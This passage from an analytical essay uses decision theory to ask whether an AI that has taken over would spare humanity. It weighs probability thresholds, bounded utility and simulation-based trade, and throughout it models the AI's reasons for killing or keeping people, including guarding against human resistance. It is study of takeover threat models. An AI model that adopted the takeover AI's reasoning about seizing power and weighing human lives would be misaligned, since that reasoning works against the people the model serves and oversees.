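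His point about competing bidders still holds. The AI might be able to trade with other AIs too. One that wants staples could offer to turn two of its planets into paperclips in return for one planet of staples. Such offers affect how much the AI gives up by sparing humanity more than they affect the chance of repayment. If the AI could trade the Earth for two planets, sparing us would mean giving up two planets instead of one. Matolcsi's ten planets would still be the better deal, but the chance of repayment needed to break even would rise from one in eleven to one in six.

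### Payers who want something else

A simulator that could reward the AI may not want humans left alive on Earth. Matolcsi says his plan could fail if the AI thinks of so many possible simulators, with so many different aims, that successful humans no longer stand out. The AI could then ignore all the simulators, or try to please whichever ones seemed most likely, and those might not be friendly. He doubts that many candidates would be as plausible as our own descendants.

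Soares thinks the most likely buyers are aliens the AI meets as it expands, and that they may buy scans of human brains. An AI could kill everyone, store the scans and sell them later. Some aliens would revive us and treat us well, and Soares now accepts that the share who would do so because of a binding bargain is not vanishingly small. Others would use us for their own purposes. Oblivion is still his first answer to what we should expect after an AI takeover.

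So the AI needs the chance that someone will pay it for sparing humans, not the chance that anyone will pay it for anything to do with them. Suppose it has a thousand possible payers, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being real. The chance that at least one of them is real is about 1 in 100, but if fewer than ten want humans left alive, the chance that one of those is real is below Buffon's threshold.

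### How the AI groups its payers

Suppose instead that all thousand want humans left alive. At most one of them is real, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being real, so the chance that someone repays the AI is 1 in 100. The least generous would give 1.001% of all the resources the AI could reach, the next 1.002%, and so on up to 2%. Sparing humanity takes a billionth of those resources, and the AI knows exactly what it will own otherwise. The expected repayment is about 150,000 times that billionth.

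The AI ignores chances below 1 in 10,000. The chance that any particular payer repays it is 1 in 100,000, which is below that threshold, but the chance that at least one of them does is 1 in 100, which is well above it. Kosonen describes several ways of ignoring small chances, and they give different answers about whether the AI should count the repayment.

**Naive discounting** drops every improbable outcome, so the AI must decide what counts as one outcome. Kosonen suggests treating two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. The AI prefers each payment to the one just below it, so it has a thousand separate outcomes, drops them all, and refuses to spare humanity. If every payer offered exactly 1%, the AI wouldn't care which of them was real, so it would have a single outcome with a chance of 1 in 100 and would spare us.

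Kosonen considers letting the agent lower its threshold when every outcome is too improbable to count, but that wouldn't help here because it is still very probable that nobody rewards the AI for sparing humanity.

**Lexical discounting** works the same way, except that the dropped outcomes can break a tie. The AI still refuses to spare humanity, because doing so takes a billionth of all resources and so there is no tie.

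Under both rules, a better offer can also lead the AI to refuse. Suppose there are only ten payers, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being real and each offering 1%. Together they reach 1 in 10,000, which is just enough to count, so the AI spares humans. Then one of them doubles its offer. The AI now has one outcome with a chance of 9 in 100,000 and another with a chance of 1 in 100,000. Both are below the threshold, so it ignores them and refuses, even though no part of the deal has got worse. Kosonen makes the same objection with small sums of money. The rules violate a principle Kosonen calls statewise dominance, which says that a rational agent should prefer one option to another if it is at least as good whatever happens, and sometimes better.

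**State discounting** ignores improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes. The rule doesn't specify how to divide the world into states, and the AI's decision depends on the division. If the AI counts two states as different whenever they lead to different payments, it again has a thousand tiny chances and refuses. If it divides states only by whether they contain anyone who would repay it, it has a 1 in 100 chance and accepts. Kosonen discusses a similar move, in which a donor divides the world according to whether a donation would prevent a catastrophe, and Kosonen finds it arbitrary.

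**Stochastic discounting** avoids the problem by using the chance of getting at least a certain amount. The AI multiplies the smallest payment by the chance of receiving at least that much. It then takes the small increase from that payment to the next, multiplies it by the chance of receiving at least the larger payment, and adds the result to the total. It repeats this step until the chance falls below the threshold. In this case it reaches the tenth most generous payer. It treats the nine more generous payers as if they offered the same as the tenth, which makes almost no difference to the total, so it spares humanity.

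**Tail discounting**, the repaired rule that Beckstead and Thomas describe, ignores the best and worst outcomes, up to a total probability equal to the threshold at each end. The AI therefore ignores its ten most generous payers. The other 990 are worth about 148,000 times the cost, so it spares humanity under this rule too. In *How to discount small probabilities*, Pruss (2022) proposes a similar rule that covers only half as much probability at each end and reduces extreme payments to the level of the cut-off instead of ignoring them. Here this affects only the five most generous payers.

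| Rule | One payer, chance 1 in 100,000 | A thousand payers, all offering different amounts | A thousand payers, all offering 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Refuses | Refuses | Spares |
| Lexical | Refuses | Refuses | Spares |
| State | Refuses | Refuses | Spares |
| Stochastic | Refuses | Spares | Spares |
| Tail | Refuses | Spares | Spares |

With tail discounting, the AI's refusal in the case of a single payer depends on it knowing what it will own otherwise, which a real AI wouldn't know. It might reach much more of the universe than it expects, for example because the nearest aliens are further away. If it has a reasonable chance of ending up that rich anyway, being repaid no longer puts it at the extreme end of its range, so it counts even a 1 in 100,000 chance of being repaid by a single payer. Kosonen points out the equivalent problem in Pascal's mugging, where tail discounting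 implies that you should pay the mugger if you already have a fair chance of a reward that large for some unrelated reason. This is a flaw in a rule meant to resist muggers, but here it would favor sparing humanity.

Stochastic discounting has two forms. One depends on the total the agent ends up with and has the same weakness. The other, which Kosonen thinks is closer to the reason for ignoring small chances, depends only on gains and losses compared with doing nothing. An AI that used this second form would still ignore the lone payer.

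Pruss also suggests applying the rule to whole policies instead of single decisions, because small chances add up when they come up often enough. An AI that expected to meet a thousand species, with a separate 1 in 100,000 chance of repayment for sparing each one, could consider a policy of sparing them all. That policy would have about a 1 in 100 chance of bringing at least one repayment, and humans would be among the species spared.

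### A dilemma for any way of grouping

An AI that ignores small chances needs a rule for which ones to group together, because some lotteries consist entirely of improbable outcomes that nobody should ignore. The rule must distinguish these from the small chances that lead to fanatical verdicts. In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, named for Nicolaus Bernoulli's idea of ignoring small chances, Cibinel (2023) argues that any such rule will either bring back fanatical verdicts as bad as those of ordinary expected value, or lead to cyclic preferences, where the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

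Pooling brings back the fanaticism that the threshold was supposed to stop, in which an AI acts on tiny chances of enormous rewards. Suppose 999 of the thousand payers each offer only a ten-billionth of all resources, a tenth of what sparing humans takes, and the last one offers 1%. An AI that treats "someone repays me" as a single outcome gives it a chance of 1 in 100 and values it at the average payment. The expected repayment is then about a hundred times what sparing humans takes, and nearly all of it comes from one payer with a 1 in 100,000 chance. The small payers add almost nothing to the expected repayment, but they raise the combined probability above the threshold. Even if the large payer's chance were one in a trillion, a large enough offer would have the same effect.

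The essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* identifies the same problem and proposes grouping only payments of similar size, such as those within a factor of ten. That would exclude the big payer in this example and still let the AI pool offers of between 1% and 2%. But the groups can overlap. An offer of 5% is within a factor of ten of both 1% and 20%, which are not within a factor of ten of each other, so the AI has to decide where to put it. The essay also concedes that the proposal fails for a lottery with two million equally likely prizes, each a hundred times larger than the last. No two prizes are similar enough to group, so the agent ignores them all.

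The cycles come from grouping differently in each comparison. Kosonen shows this for a form of state discounting that compares options two at a time. In an example adapted from Kosonen's, an AI has two possible payers, at most one of them real. Each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being real and offers 1% of all resources. One will pay as long as humans survive in any form, the other only if the Earth is preserved. The AI can preserve the Earth for a billionth of its resources, keep people only as uploads for a trillionth, or do neither.

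- **The Earth or nothing:** If the AI preserves the Earth, both payers would give it the same amount, so it groups them. Their combined chance is 1 in 10,000, which counts, and it prefers to preserve the Earth.
- **Nothing or uploads:** Only one payer accepts uploads. Its chance is too small to count, so the AI prefers to do nothing.
- **Uploads or the Earth:** The two payers now lead to different results, because only one of them pays in both cases. The AI treats them separately and ignores both. Uploads are cheaper, so it prefers uploads.

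The AI prefers the Earth to nothing, nothing to uploads, and uploads to the Earth. Whatever it does, it would rather do something else.

The AI could avoid the cycle by comparing all three options at once. It would then always count the two payers separately and ignore both, so everyone would die. But if uploads had been technically impossible, it would have preserved the Earth. The AI would therefore save nobody because it had the option of saving people using few resources, even though it never takes that option.

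Kosonen's form of stochastic discounting based on gains and losses does better in these examples. It gives each option a single value, so its preferences can't form a cycle while the starting point stays fixed, and it treats the one big offer in the first example as no larger than the others. But it sometimes prefers an option with a worse chance of doing well at every level, and a trader could exploit it with a money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss.

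For an AI that pools its possible payers, how it groups them could therefore matter more than the threshold. The better rules that Kosonen describes would all lead it to spare humans when a thousand payers make similar offers, even if none of those payers would count alone. A person trying to persuade such an AI should probably describe many ordinary payers instead of one very rich one.

This works only if the payers' chances are separate enough to add up. Kosonen imagines a googolplex of people who all face the same mugger. Even if they all pay, the chance that anyone gets the reward stays tiny, because either the mugger has magic powers or he doesn't. Possible payers could be linked in the same way. Soares expects failures to be correlated across branches and across the aliens who might otherwise insure one another. If all thousand payers depend on a single assumption with a 1 in 100,000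 chance of being true, the chance that any of them pays is also 1 in 100,000, however they are grouped. The AI would do better to look for payers who depend on different assumptions. Payment from simulators, distant trading partners or aliens it might meet in person always depends on somebody powerful caring about humans, so the chances aren't completely independent, but they don't all require the AI to be in a simulation or to believe in acausal trade.

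## What the same rule does to the reasons for killing

A defender of thresholds could reply that the rule isn't biased against humans. An AI that ignores an improbable reward for sparing people also ignores an improbable danger from leaving them alive. If it is slightly fond of them, it gives that fondness full weight, because it is certain of its own preferences. On this view, a threshold makes an AI more likely to kill in some situations and less likely in others.

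The rule treats reasons for killing and reasons for sparing alike, but the results are uneven. Once the repayment no longer counts, removing only some of the AI's reasons for killing changes nothing unless the AI also has a likely reason to spare humanity.

### Whether the cost is certain

In the worked example, the AI loses a billionth of all resources whatever happens. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, the AI gives up its planet only in base reality, because a simulated planet is worth nothing to an AI that wants real paperclips. So the loss is uncertain too, and an AI that is almost sure it is in a simulation could ignore it.

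Under Buffon's threshold, an AI would ignore the chance that it is in base reality only if that chance were below 1 in 10,000. If one civilisation in a thousand builds AI that shares its aims, each of these civilisations would have to run about ten million simulations to bring the chance that low. An AI that believed they had done so would spare humans for any reward at all. An expected-value maximiser that gave base reality a 1 in 100,000 chance would spare them for any reward above a hundred-thousandth of a planet. Matolcsi offers ten planets, so the threshold makes no practical difference here.

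The AI can ignore both the cost and the reward only if it thinks it is probably in a simulation whose operators won't reward it for sparing humans. Suppose it gives a 1 in 100,000 chance to a simulation whose operators would give it ten planets for sparing humans, a 1 in 50,000 chance to base reality, and the rest to simulations whose operators don't care what happens to humans. It ignores the first two chances because they are so small, so sparing and killing are tied. If it uses small chances to break ties, it spares humans, because the reward is ten times the cost and half as likely. The rule no longer favors killing, but it also removes most of the AI's reason to conquer the universe, which was only worth doing in base reality.

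Matolcsi describes an argument in the other direction. In a simulation we might get to keep a server and perhaps a few planets, while in base reality we could have the whole universe, so we should act as if we were in base reality even if we probably aren't. He calls this the inverse of Pascal's Wager but doesn't quite accept it, because the simulators' universe could be far bigger than ours. The argument might persuade a maximiser, but a threshold user would dismiss it once the chance of base reality fell below t.

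Few AIs are likely to be that sure. Soares thinks that only a small share of his own copies are in simulations. Matolcsi guesses that the share is quite high, but a high share can still be far below 9,999 in 10,000. If the AI thinks there is even a 1 in 5,000 chance that it is in base reality, Buffon's threshold leaves the cost in the calculation, although the cost is uncertain.

Sparing humans might also cause no delay. Matolcsi suggests that a careful AI would want to make its successors reliable before launching probes it might lose control of, and that it could build its factories on Mars in the meantime. But an AI that ignores the reward because its probability is below the threshold t would still refuse to spare humans unless the chance of losing anything was also below t.

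### Goals that an AI either achieves or doesn't

Some AIs might care only about surviving indefinitely, or about finishing a task that is hard but limited. Matolcsi thinks humans could get better terms from these AIs, because one more planet would help them little and being shut down in a simulation would mean total failure. His simulators would guarantee success to an AI that handed power to a successor aligned with humanity. An AI that merely spared humans would get a 50% chance of success, and one that harmed them unnecessarily would get 25% at most.

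An AI could still use an extra planet to check its finished work again or store more backup copies of itself. Suppose that killing humans would raise its chance of success in base reality, which is already about 90%, by one in a billion. Suppose also that the AI thinks there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that it is in one of Matolcsi's simulations, where sparing humans would raise its chance of success from 25% to 50%. Sparing them then adds 1 in 400,000 to its overall chance of success and subtracts about one in a billion. The gain is about 2,500 times the loss, so an AI that maximises its chance of success would spare humans.

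Whether a threshold user ignores that one in a billion depends on what it applies the threshold to. If it ignores improbable outcomes, it ignores nothing here, because the only outcomes are success and failure, and both are fairly likely whatever it does. It counts the extra planet in full, and the repayment too, because success granted by a simulator is the same outcome as any other success. So it spares humans, just as the maximiser does.

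In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) distinguishes small probabilities from small differences in probability. A voter's favourite candidate usually has a reasonable chance of winning, and one vote changes that chance only slightly. Neither a win nor a loss is improbable, so a rule for ignoring improbable outcomes may not exclude the change. Tarsney argues that tail discounting can be just as fanatical as expected value when a choice slightly shifts a moderate chance of something enormous.

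To ignore the extra planet, the AI has to apply its threshold to states of the world, divided according to whether its choice matters:

| State | Chance | With a threshold of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI succeeds whatever it does | About 90% | Counts |
| The AI fails whatever it does | About 10% | Counts |
| The AI succeeds only if it kills humans | About 1 in a billion | Ignored |
| The AI succeeds only if it spares humans | 1 in 400,000 | Ignored |

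The donor in Kosonen's example divides the world in the same way, and ignores a 1 in 10 billion chance that giving $10,000 to AI safety will prevent a catastrophe. Kosonen finds this division arbitrary, partly because it groups together catastrophes that differ in value. That objection is weaker for an AI with an all-or-nothing goal, because every success is worth the same to it.

If the AI ignores both of the small-probability states, sparing and killing are tied, and an AI that breaks ties by expected value spares humans. If only one of the two chances were below the threshold, the AI would act on the larger one, as a maximiser would. So for a goal of this kind, neither way of applying the threshold makes the AI prefer killing when a maximiser would spare. At most, the threshold leaves the AI indifferent, which is dangerous only if the AI has no way of breaking ties.

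### The danger from surviving humans

The AI might also kill humans to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that taking people apart would be easier than setting up a monitoring system that could catch every attempt, especially if people were trying to evade it.

Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and still have much less than a one in a billion chance of serious trouble from humans. Another commenter added that several superintelligent guards for every living person wouldn't use much more energy than the people themselves.

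An AI that uses any threshold near Buffon's ignores a one-in-a-billion danger from humans. If the danger is that the AI would lose everything, a maximiser would give up as much as a billionth of all resources to avoid it, which is the amount that sparing humans takes in the worked example. The threshold therefore helps humans by making the AI ignore a reason for killing them that is as large as the one that remains, which is the resources it would gain.

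In the worked example, this doesn't change either decision. A maximiser now counts two billionths against sparing humans, but it still spares them because the expected repayment is a ten-millionth, which is fifty times as much. The threshold user still refuses because it counts only one billionth against sparing them and nothing in favour.

The result changes if nobody is offering a reward and the AI likes humans a little. Suppose it values their survival at one and a half billionths of all resources. The threshold user counts the cost of sparing them as one billionth, so it spares them. The maximiser also counts the danger of sparing them, which raises the cost to two billionths, so it kills them.

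The rule affects the reasons for killing only while the danger from humans is small enough to ignore, and the danger probably won't be that small during the takeover itself. An AI that thought humans had a 1 in 100 chance of stopping it would take that chance into account with or without a threshold. Christiano thinks that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt also expects more deaths if the AIs are less powerful. Leaving aside extinction from industrial expansion, he guesses that the takeover kills about 25% of people on average and has a 5% chance of causing extinction. He adds that an AI might want to kill fewer people to keep some human allies for a while.

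Small dangers can also add up. Matolcsi wants the AI to promise humans at least a billion years on Earth. If they had a one in a trillion chance of defeating it each year, their chance over the whole period would be about 1 in 1,000. An AI that judged each year separately would ignore the danger, but one that judged the whole promise would count it. (A constant yearly chance is probably too pessimistic, because the AI would be harder to defeat once it had spread to other galaxies.)

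It also matters here whether the AI applies its threshold to outcomes or to states. If it already has a 1 in 100 chance of losing everything to aliens or a rival AI, losing everything isn't an improbable outcome, so a threshold on outcomes won't remove the extra one in a billion chance that comes from humans. A threshold on states will remove it if the AI treats the cases where sparing humans causes its defeat as a separate state.

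### A slight liking or dislike for humans

Christiano thinks the main question is whether the AI has even a tiny preference for or against humans, because that would outweigh the resources at stake. He says a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend much more than this on many minor aims, such as respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist.

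No threshold would remove a preference like this for human survival, although it might become negligible once the AI had galaxies to spend.

In a later comment, Greenblatt estimated about a 35% chance that an AI would care enough about keeping humans alive to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on it. He estimated about a 75% chance that trade would give it a reason to spend that much, if it cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for something else. A threshold could reduce the 75%, because an AI might ignore a trading partner who would have kept its side of the deal, but it doesn't affect the 35%.

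Dislikes also count in full. Christiano mentions AIs that don't like humans very much, or that want to turn the Earth itself into a giant data centre. Greenblatt thinks motives like these are unlikely and gives them about a 4% chance of causing extinction. Suppose the AI in the worked example would give up ten billionths of all resources to be rid of us. Sparing us takes another one billionth, so its reasons to kill us total eleven billionths. A maximiser weighs that against an expected reward of a hundred billionths and spares us. A threshold user ignores the reward, so it acts on its small reasons to kill us.

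A liking for humans also has to be reasonably certain. If an AI thought there was a 1 in 100,000 chance that human lives mattered enormously by its own standards, it would ignore that chance as readily as it ignores the simulators.

### Waiting for better evidence

An AI that doubts it will be rewarded for sparing humans could postpone the decision, because it can still kill them later if no reward is coming but can't easily undo killing them. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who maximises expected utility always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an early version of the argument in a paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

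Good's proof doesn't cover an agent that ignores small chances. Suppose the AI in the worked example could wait and then learn for certain whether anyone would reward it. It ignores the 1 in 100,000 chance that someone would, so it expects to learn that nobody will. It was already going to act on that assumption, so the information has no value to it. If waiting has any disadvantage at all, it therefore kills everyone now.

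*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) describes a similar result for insurance. Someone confident enough to go without insurance gains nothing from a small piece of information about the risk, because even bad news wouldn't make them buy a policy. The AI's information, by contrast, would be strong enough to change its decision, but the AI ignores the chance of receiving it.

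Weaker evidence can be more useful to an AI that ignores probabilities below a threshold. Suppose the AI would otherwise rule out repayment completely, but a test has a 1 in 10 chance of raising its estimate to 1 in 10,000. A 1 in 10 chance is easily large enough to count, and if the test did raise the estimate, the AI would count the repayment and spare humans.

Whether the AI runs the test depends on how it plans ahead. It could ask how good its choice would look after the result came in. In that case, there is a 1 in 10 chance that it will value the repayment at a millionth of all resources, so the test is worth about a ten-millionth, a hundred times the resources needed to spare humans. Or it could calculate the chance of each final outcome now. The overall chance of repayment is still 1 in 100,000, so it ignores the repayment. It then counts only the 1 in 10 chance that its future self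 will give up a billionth of all resources for nothing, so it would give up a small amount to avoid the test.

An AI that rounds a small chance down to zero because its evidence is poor, as Rethink Priorities recommends in some cases, has a better reason to wait. It ignores the chance only because it can't estimate it properly, so evidence that would make a proper estimate possible could be valuable.

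Waiting to decide whether to spare humans would still set the AI back. It wouldn't lose much sunlight until it had surrounded the Sun with collectors, but keeping the Earth habitable could slow its industry from the beginning. By the time it was clever enough to judge whether anyone would reward it for sparing humans, it might already have suffered most of the losses from doing so. A threshold user that still thought a reward too improbable would kill them to avoid the remaining losses.

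Matolcsi's penalty for testing whether the world is a simulation might stop a maximiser from looking for evidence too early. It wouldn't deter an agent that uses the threshold, because that agent already ignores the reward.

Killing people and storing scans of their brains would be another way to put off part of the decision. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes argued that this would keep the most options open, because scans would appeal to a wider range of buyers and the AI could rebuild the solar system if a buyer wanted it. Greenblatt replied that keeping people physically alive wouldn't take many more resources, and that he expects many buyers to care about what the humans want. A threshold user might still choose the scans if the chance of a sale exceeded t only with the wider range of buyers.

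### The goals that leave the tilt in place

The tilt is clearest for an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount, as Soares assumes when he discusses a paperclip maximiser. Such an AI always has a use for another star, so it always gives up something of value by sparing humans. If it is repaid, it ends up richer than it otherwise would have been, but that is a separate outcome, which a threshold can remove.

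Real AIs may want several things at once. Greenblatt finds it plausible that a superintelligence will care about more than how much matter it can arrange to its liking. An AI that values extra resources less as it gets richer would lose less by sparing humans, but it would still lose something.

Even a faint interest in resources, such as wanting a few more paperclips, can make an AI that cares mainly about survival favour killing humans again. If the AI applies its threshold to outcomes, it now counts surviving on a simulator's server separately from surviving with a universe full of paperclips, which is slightly better. The chance of surviving on the server is below t, so the AI ignores it. If the AI applies its threshold to states, it ignores the state in which sparing humans would save its life. In both cases, it considers only the paperclips it would probably lose by sparing humans,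 so it kills everyone, even though a maximiser that cared far more about survival than paperclips would have spared them.

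## Bounded utility in place of a threshold

An agent could resist offers like Pascal's mugging without ignoring small chances if it had bounded utility, meaning that no outcome could give it more than a fixed amount of utility, however many resources it gained. Near that limit, more galaxies add almost no utility, so a tiny chance of a billion more adds almost none either. Kosonen calls this the orthodox view in decision theory, because the usual axioms for maximising expected utility imply that utility is bounded.

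Whether a ceiling would help humans depends on whether the AI has it as well as a threshold or instead of one.

### Keeping the threshold or dropping it

Suppose the AI has both a probability threshold t and a ceiling on its utility. It still ignores any repayment whose chance is below t. The ceiling makes the resources needed to spare humans less valuable to an AI that already owns a great deal, but losing them is still worse than losing nothing, so the AI refuses to spare humans.

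An AI whose utility goes completely flat is an exception. Suppose it wants ten units of resources, has no use for an eleventh, and owns twenty. It loses nothing by giving up a billionth of them to spare humans, so sparing and killing are tied, and an AI that uses small chances of reward to break ties spares them. But it has to be confident of ending up with at least ten units. If an AI with Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 sees a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling short, it counts that chance and refuses to spare them.

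Now suppose the AI has a ceiling and no threshold. Let L be the utility it loses by sparing humans if its world is real, and let M be the ceiling, with the worst outcome at zero. No repayment can raise its utility by more than M, so sparing humans is worth at most

pM − (1 − p)L.

This is negative whenever p is below L/(M + L), which is very close to L/M when L is tiny. Below that chance, the AI refuses every offer, just as a threshold user does. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if there are cases where no increase in a payoff, however large, makes up for a slight drop in its probability. They show that an agent maximising expected value is timid exactly when its utility has a ceiling.

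So a ceiling on utility also produces a cut-off, but one that depends on how much utility the AI would lose by sparing humans. If the AI finds a way to spare them that loses it half as much, the cut-off halves, whereas Buffon's threshold stays at 1 in 10,000.

### An example with exponential utility

Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, recommend a particular bounded function,

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

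where w is the AI's wealth and α sets how quickly extra wealth loses its value. They had a different purpose in mind. They want developers to pay AIs not to rebel, which would be ruinous if the AI valued the universe in proportion to its size. With α at 0.01 per dollar, an AI that has a 50% chance of seizing the universe would rather have a 51% chance of about $394. They accept that no such deal would hold back an AI that was almost certain to win. An AI that has already won is well past that point, but its preferences would still determine what it did with the Earth. (Whether developers could instil such preferences, and whether a powerful AI would keep them, are separate matters.)

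If wealth is measured in units that make α equal to 1, the first unit takes the AI 63% of the way to the ceiling, and five units take it more than 99% of the way. Suppose an AI that has taken over in base reality holds 20 units and would have to give up a billionth of them, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ units, to spare humans. An AI in a simulation gets one unit if it spares them and nothing if it refuses.

- **In base reality**, sparing humans lowers the AI's utility by about e^(−20) × 2 × 10⁻⁸, which is 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁷.
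- **In the simulation**, it raises the AI's utility from 0 to 1 − e^(−1), which is about 0.63.

The bounded AI breaks even when the chance of being in the simulation is about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, or 1 in 15 quadrillion. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would need a chance of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million. Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion is almost eight times higher than the bounded AI's break-even chance. At a chance of 1 in 100,000, an AI using Buffon's number as its threshold would refuse, but the bounded AI's expected gain is about 150 billion times its expected loss.

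The verdict reverses because the AI is rich in the situation where it gives up wealth to spare humanity, but poor in the one where someone rewards it for doing so. A little extra wealth adds about 485 million times as much utility for an AI with nothing as for an AI with 20 units.

The same effect lowers the break-even chance for Matolcsi's offer of ten planets for one from 1 in 11 to about 1 in 5 billion. A planet is a tiny part of a unit in either world, but it is worth 485 million times more to the AI in the simulation. An AI with both a ceiling and Buffon's threshold would accept the offer at any chance down to 1 in 10,000, so adding a ceiling helps when the chance of repayment is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 11. Below 1 in 10,000, the AI would refuse because of the threshold, whereas with only a ceiling it would keep accepting down to about 1 in 5 billion.

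These results depend heavily on the invented figure of 20 units. With 10 units, still giving up a billionth of them, the AI breaks even at about 7 × 10⁻¹³. With one unit, it breaks even at 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 10⁻⁹ under linear utility, so the ceiling barely helps. Thornley and MacAskill's own example implies far more than 20 units. It sets α at 0.01 per dollar, which makes one unit $100 and 20 units only $2,000. An AI that owned galaxies would hold so many units that its loss would round to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic, and almost any other preference, for or against humans, would outweigh that loss.

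The example also works only if the simulated AI does badly when it refuses to spare humans. The server that Matolcsi would let it keep is presumably close to nothing, but if the simulators gave it five units out of kindness, one more unit for sparing humans would be worth about 150 times less to it than if it had nothing.

### How the cut-off moves

In the table, the repayment stays at one unit while the amount the AI gives up varies. Each entry is the chance of repayment the AI needs.

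| Share of the AI's 20 units given up | Linear utility | Exponential utility | Linear utility with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 10 in 11 | 1 in 14,000 | 10 in 11 |
| One thousandth | 1 in 51 | 1 in 15 billion | 1 in 51 |
| One billionth | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 15 quadrillion | 1 in 10,000 |
| One trillionth | 1 in 50 billion | 1 in 15 quintillion | 1 in 10,000 |

The argument that keeping humans takes few resources has some force with an AI whose utility is bounded. If the AI keeps people only as uploads, which Greenblatt thinks might take a trillionth of its resources, it can accept a chance of reward a thousand times smaller than before. For an AI that ignores chances below a threshold, the smallest chance it will act on stays the same.

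The first row is much odder, because this AI would give up half of everything it owns for a 1 in 14,000 chance of getting back a twentieth. Kosonen describes the same fault in a case about the past. Suppose humanity's past was probably great, but there is a small chance that it was mediocre. One option creates very many happy lives if the past was great, and the other creates a few if it was mediocre. If a great past already brings the world close to the upper bound on utility, an agent with bounded utility may choose a small chance of a few lives over a large chance of very many. Kosonen counts this against bounded utility. The same kind of preference is why the AI in the example spares us, since the AI gives up something in a probable world where it is rich for the sake of an improbable world where it is poor.

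A utility function can bend like this without having a ceiling. If utility is the natural logarithm of 1 + w, it grows without limit, but ever more slowly. On the original offer, an AI with this function breaks even at a probability of about 1 in 730 million. That is roughly 15 times better for humans than the linear figure, but far from the exponential one.

### Why larger promises don't help

In the example, one unit already brings the simulated AI 63% of the way to the ceiling. If the simulators promised it an infinite amount instead, the break-even chance would fall only from 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁷. Below that, they have nothing left to offer. Kosonen makes the corresponding point about Pascal's mugging. A person with bounded utility will always pay something for a tiny chance of a huge reward, but there is a limit to how much, whatever the mugger promises. (The mugger might still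 take everything by coming back repeatedly.)

The logarithmic AI has no such limit in principle. But at a chance of 1 in 10 billion, the simulators would have to promise it about 680 times as much as it could own by winning, so in practice it may be just as hard to persuade.

Matolcsi's idea of making the AI hope for a share of a vast outside universe therefore does little to persuade an AI with bounded utility to spare humanity. Once the AI expects a few units, a larger universe makes no difference. His other policy, running a million simulations with ten planets in each, works well for such an AI because it makes repayment more likely.

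Competing offers are a more serious problem. Thornley and MacAskill point out that outsiders can't make up for an AI's lack of trust by offering more. They see this as a safeguard, since an AI should trust its developers more than strangers, but it would work against humans if the AI found the less friendly bidder more believable. Suppose one simulator wants humans alive, another wants them dead, and the AI can satisfy only one. The AI gives the first a 1 in 100,000 chance of being real and the second a 1 in 60,000 chance. If the second offers a single unit, the first can't win even by offering the entire universe.

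Threats are different from rewards, because the exponential utility function has a ceiling but no floor. If some outcomes count as negative wealth, utility can fall rapidly and without limit. A 1 in 10²⁰ chance of ending up at minus 50 units would lower the AI's expected utility by about 50 times the difference in utility between zero wealth and the ceiling. Matolcsi refuses on moral grounds to threaten AIs, but other simulators might do so, and an AI that was safe from extravagant bribes could still give in.

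### A rich AI has more to fear from humans

The argument so far assumes that the AI loses only resources by sparing people. If survivors also have a one in a billion chance of defeating it and taking everything, an AI with bounded utility looks much less safe.

Another galaxy hardly matters to an AI with 20 units, but losing all 20 would take its utility from the ceiling to zero. A one in a billion chance of that loss lowers its expected utility by 10⁻⁹, about 24 million times as much as giving up the resources does. The chance of repayment it needs to break even therefore rises from 1 in 15 quadrillion to 1 in 630 million. A linear AI facing the same danger needs a chance of about 1 in 25 million, so the ceiling still favours humans, but the advantage shrinks from a factor of 300 million to 25.

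However, the bounded AI could devote a millionth of its resources to guarding against humans and lose only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ in utility, a small fraction of what it loses from the danger. If this brought the danger down to one in a quadrillion, the break-even chance would fall to about 1 in 15 trillion. Most of the advantage over linear utility would return, provided that guards can be that reliable.

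Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge a more serious version of the problem, in which a risk-averse AI that cares only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny risk of an even worse fate. They advise against combining their utility function with unconstrained welfare maximisation.

### One world or all of them

One argument in forum discussions of this trade also depends on diminishing returns. It starts from the inverse of Pascal's Wager, on which a paperclip maximiser should act as though it were in base reality. But if the AI would rather have a large chance of some paperclips in every universe than a small chance of a great many, a trade is possible. Humans who win could make a few paperclips in their universes, and in return AIs that win would leave humans alone in theirs. Its proponents conclude that it would be good if AIs turned out to have concave utility,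 meaning that each extra unit adds less utility than the one before.

The worked example uses this reasoning, which assumes that the AI judges each world separately. The main objection is that the AI might instead want to maximise the total number of paperclips across all worlds. If the many-worlds interpretation is right, or if the universe is big enough to contain many civilisations like ours, then worlds where humans win and worlds where AIs win both exist.

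For that AI, p is no longer a chance. It is the share of AIs in its position that live in simulations whose operators pay. If all of these AIs spare humans, each one in base reality gives up 2 × 10⁻⁸ units and each one in a simulation gains one unit. The total rises if

p × 1 is greater than (1 − p) × 2 × 10⁻⁸,

so the AI spares humans if p is above about 2 × 10⁻⁸. This is exactly the linear answer. Utility still levels off as the total grows, but the AI always prefers a higher total to a lower one, so the ceiling has no effect on the choice. The rich AI and the poor AI now contribute to the same sum, and a unit taken from one is worth as much as a unit given to the other.

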